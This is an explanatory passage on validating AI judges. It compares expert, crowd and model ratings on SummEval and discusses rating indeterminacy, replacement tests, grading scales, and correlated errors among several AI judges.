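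A weak judge doesn't explain it either, since the experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. Narayanan also tested smaller versions of the model. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest version to 0.55 for the largest, which is 64 times the size, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

### What did each panel respond to?

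People use SummEval to find out which systems write better summaries, so Narayanan calculated how much of the variance in each panel's ratings depended on which system wrote the summary and how much on which article it summarised. Even random ratings would produce small differences between systems and between articles. The share of variance expected by chance is the number of systems or articles minus one, divided by the number of summaries minus one, which is 15 ÷ 1,599 for systems and 99 ÷ 1,599 for articles.

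| Source of ratings | Variance explained by system | Variance explained by article |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 18–34% | 5–23% |
| Crowd | 0.6–1.2% | 11–16% |
| AI judge | 32–45% | 13–18% |
| Expected by chance | 0.9% | 6.2% |

The crowdworkers' ratings contain no detectable information about which system is better. If they give high scores to summaries of certain articles, every system benefits equally, because every system summarised those articles. The experts' ratings did distinguish between systems, but for every quality except consistency they also depended on the article.

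About 83 per cent of the variance in the crowd's average ratings is reliable, but the article and the system together explain at most 17 per cent of the variance. Most of what the crowdworkers agreed about must therefore have differed between summaries of the same article, and nobody has identified what it was. A clerical error could produce this pattern. If someone had attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another and their scores would still vary by article, but the differences between systems would vanish, along with nearly all the correlation with the experts. There is no evidence that this happened, but no measure of agreement among the crowdworkers could rule it out.

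When the experts first rated the summaries, they agreed less than the crowd did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.49. Their alpha rose to 0.71 in a second round, in which they could see one another's first scores. The reliability formula counts this convergence as information about the summaries, though the experts may have influenced one another. A new panel of experts working independently might therefore match the first panel less well than the formula predicts.

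Narayanan's results show that a judge's correlation with "humans" means little unless the developer says which humans. They don't show that expertise caused the gap or that the experts were right, because she tested one dataset and one family of models, and the two panels followed different procedures. Few datasets allow the whole comparison, so it is hard to know how often panels differ in this way. Of the 13 that Narayanan examined, only SummEval allowed it for individual items. The DICES safety ratings, for example, come from identifiable panels that rated the same conversations, but a single AI system produced all the answers, so the ratings can't show whether a panel tells systems apart. Narayanan cites a similar case in machine translation, where professional translators and crowdworkers ranked the systems quite differently.

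### Items with more than one acceptable rating

A single panel can also mislead if its raters consider several answers acceptable but have to choose one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call having several acceptable answers "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

Take a post that 40 per cent of people consider clearly not toxic, while the other 60 per cent think either answer is reasonable. If everyone in doubt answers "not toxic" when forced to choose, the panel will appear unanimous. Now compare two AI judges:

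| | Answers it considers acceptable | Forced choice | Agreement with the panel's forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Both | "Toxic" | 0% |
| Judge B | Only "not toxic" | "Not toxic" | 100% |

Judge A views the post as most of the panel does but resolves the doubt differently. A moderator who wants to remove anything most people could reasonably call toxic should choose Judge A, even though Judge B has perfect agreement.

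Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't show which answers raters found acceptable unless the instructions specify what to do when more than one fits. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the judge selected for its agreement with forced choices performed up to 31 per cent worse than the judge selected by their own method. In a toxicity task from an earlier version of the paper, which used eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced choices but was 30 per cent less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small, which ranked seventh.

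The 31 per cent figure is an extreme case, and it depends on simulated responses. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume which other answers people would have accepted, using a range based on how the AI models behaved. In some tasks, the usual measures still picked the best judge. The experiments therefore show how misleading forced choices can be, but they don't establish the typical size of the error.

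The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. Another is to let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. For existing forced-choice data, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both forced-choice and mark-all-that-apply ratings for 100 items gave nearly the same benefit as having both for the whole dataset.

### Can a model replace one of the raters?

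A correlation doesn't tell a developer whether a judge is good enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with individual members of the panel:

1. Leave out one human rater.
2. For each item, check whether the model or the omitted person is closer to the remaining raters.
3. Test whether the model does at least about as well as that person overall, with an allowance for the fact that it costs less.
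4. Repeat this for every rater. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The allowance is 0.1 when the raters are crowdworkers and 0.2 when they are experts. With an allowance of 0.2, a model that equals or beats an expert on 70 per cent of items can pass even if the expert equals or beats it on 85 per cent. Calderon and colleagues argue that cheaper labels justify this, but passing doesn't mean a model is as accurate as the people it replaces.

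They tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Without worked examples in the prompt, at least one model passed on eight of the datasets. None passed against SummEval's experts without worked examples, but two did when the prompt included four. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method to data in which different people rated different items. It replaces one human rating per item with the model's and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a set margin. Models passed in about half of the real-world cases.

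Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge on their test always gives the majority's label or, for numerical ratings, the panel's average. Such a judge would reproduce every error that most of the panel makes. The test is therefore useful to someone who trusts the panel members and wants more ratings like theirs, but it can't show whether their ratings are correct.

Calderon and colleagues compare judges by the share of items on which a model equals or beats a randomly chosen rater. This measure can also favour an uninformative judge. On SummEval, the small model Mistral-7B got 0.62 and GPT-4o got 0.48, although Mistral-7B's correlation with the experts was 0.12 and GPT-4o's was 0.54. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to some ratings being much more common than others. As with rare labels, a judge can often match people just by giving the most common answer.

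### The effect of the grading scale

A judge's agreement with people can also change when only the range of the scoring scale changes. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six AI models scored 150 items from six collections, including SummEval, on three scales. Raters could give fractional scores, so they could express the same distinctions on every scale.

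| Scale | Reliability of the human average | Reliability of the AI average | Agreement between the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

All the figures are intraclass correlations, which fall if one group gives consistently higher scores than the other. Li and colleagues conclude that a scale from 0 to 5 is best overall. The differences between scales are small, however, and their ranking changes between collections. People and models agreed most about sentence similarity when they used the 100-point scale, and about chatbot answers when they used the 10-point one. Each collection supplied only 25 items, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

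The choice of items affected agreement much more than the choice of scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.91 for sentence similarity, 0.58 for SummEval and 0.52 for chatbot answers. The overall figure of 0.853 is higher than the average of the six collections, 0.72, probably because pooling them widens the range of items. For a developer who wants a judge for chatbot answers, the relevant figure is 0.52.

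### Do several AI judges add evidence?

A developer might ask several AI models and trust the answers they agree on, instead of paying for more human ratings. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, tested this with 100 excerpts from online mathematics lessons in which a pupil had made a mistake. Two researchers and three models from different companies had to choose among five causes of the mistake or say that the excerpt contained too little information. The causes included a slip in carrying out a correct method and a "conceptual gap", meaning a wrong mathematical idea. The researchers first labelled the excerpts separately, then settled their 29 disagreements without seeing the models' answers.

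| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| The two researchers before discussion | 0.59 |
| Each model with the researchers' consensus | 0.52–0.60 |
| The models with one another | 0.76–0.78 |
| The models' majority vote with the researchers' consensus | 0.57 |

Taking a majority vote did not help because the models tended to make the same mistake. Whenever the researchers had chosen a different diagnosis, the models' most common error was to diagnose a conceptual gap. The researchers judged that 21 excerpts contained too little information, while each model judged this of only 9 or 10. All three models diagnosed a conceptual gap in an excerpt where a pupil correctly works out part of a division before the recording becomes too unclear to tell what the final answer was.

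The contrast between 0.59 and 0.77 exaggerates how much more alike the models' judgments were than people's. Each model answered three times and the researchers kept its most common answer, which removes some noise, whereas each person answered once. The models also had the same written rules and the same 17 worked examples. But neither point explains why the models matched one another so much better than they matched the consensus. The examples came from people, so they should have drawn the models towards the human view.

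Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far models share their errors. Nine models from seven families labelled sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, the collection with 100 human labels per item, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the human majority. In the first set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula for correlated raters, the nine models were equivalent to

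9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones,

and no number of similar models could exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or 2.6.

| Items | Equivalent independent models | Majority of nine correct | Best single model correct | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI, first set | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| ChaosNLI, second set | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| ChaosNLI, third set | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
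| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

A developer couldn't know in advance which model would be best, so the fourth column is a demanding comparison. The result for unanimous answers matters more in practice. All nine models agreed on 319 items in the first set, and 9.1 per cent of those answers were wrong. If the errors had been independent, about 0.02 per cent would have been wrong. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, and the most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

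Kohli also estimates that human panels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters. This comparison is biased in people's favour. The simulated human panels drew labels at random from the 100 collected for each item, so their members could not share habits across items the way real people do. The human majority also defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people made could not count as an error.

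RewardBench, where models choose the better of two AI answers, avoids that second problem because its correct choices are fixed. Models shared their errors there too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found shared errors, using an answer key based on law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best model was right on 90.5 per cent. 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

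Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. One possible reason is that good models no longer make careless mistakes, so their remaining errors are on questions with a very tempting wrong answer. Another is that some "errors" are correct answers that a faulty answer key marks wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models all failed the same 6 of 46 difficult science questions. It also lists flawed questions among the possible causes, along with shared training biases and misconceptions.

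### What if the people are wrong?

When several models agree with one another and disagree with people, the people may be the ones who share a bias. The agreement figures can't settle this, because they would be the same in either case. They can even count against a judge for being right. Suppose that a panel's labels on yes-or-no questions are correct 85 per cent of the time, and a judge is correct 95 per cent of the time and makes its errors independently. The two will agree on

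0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5 per cent of the questions.

A worse judge that copied all the panel's mistakes would be correct only 85 per cent of the time but would have perfect agreement.

The human consensus in the tutoring study is open to doubt. The two researchers initially disagreed on 29 of the 100 excerpts, and the models matched their final consensus about as well as the researchers had first matched each other. Cohn and colleagues advise against treating either side's labels as the truth. But in the case of the unclear recording, the evidence favours the researchers. The rules allow a rater to withhold a diagnosis when the evidence is missing, and anyone who reads the excerpt can see that the pupil's answer is missing, so the models had no good reason to diagnose a conceptual gap, even if the pupil did have one.

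Telling a slip from a conceptual gap requires evidence from outside the excerpt. A tutor could give the pupil another problem that depends on the same idea. A pupil who had only slipped would probably solve it, while one with a wrong idea would probably make the same mistake again. Researchers could also randomly assign pupils to get help based on either the models' diagnoses or the people's, then compare how much they learn. That would test whether the labels are useful for teaching, which is why the tutoring company wants them.

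For SummEval, the best check depends on which quality is being rated. To test ratings of consistency, a researcher could insert false statements into some of the summaries and see whether the experts, the crowd and the AI judge lower their scores. To test ratings of relevance, the researcher could ask people to read only the summary and answer questions about the article's main points. Fluency is harder to separate from readers' opinions, so the developer first has to decide which readers the summaries are for, then recruit the panel from those readers.
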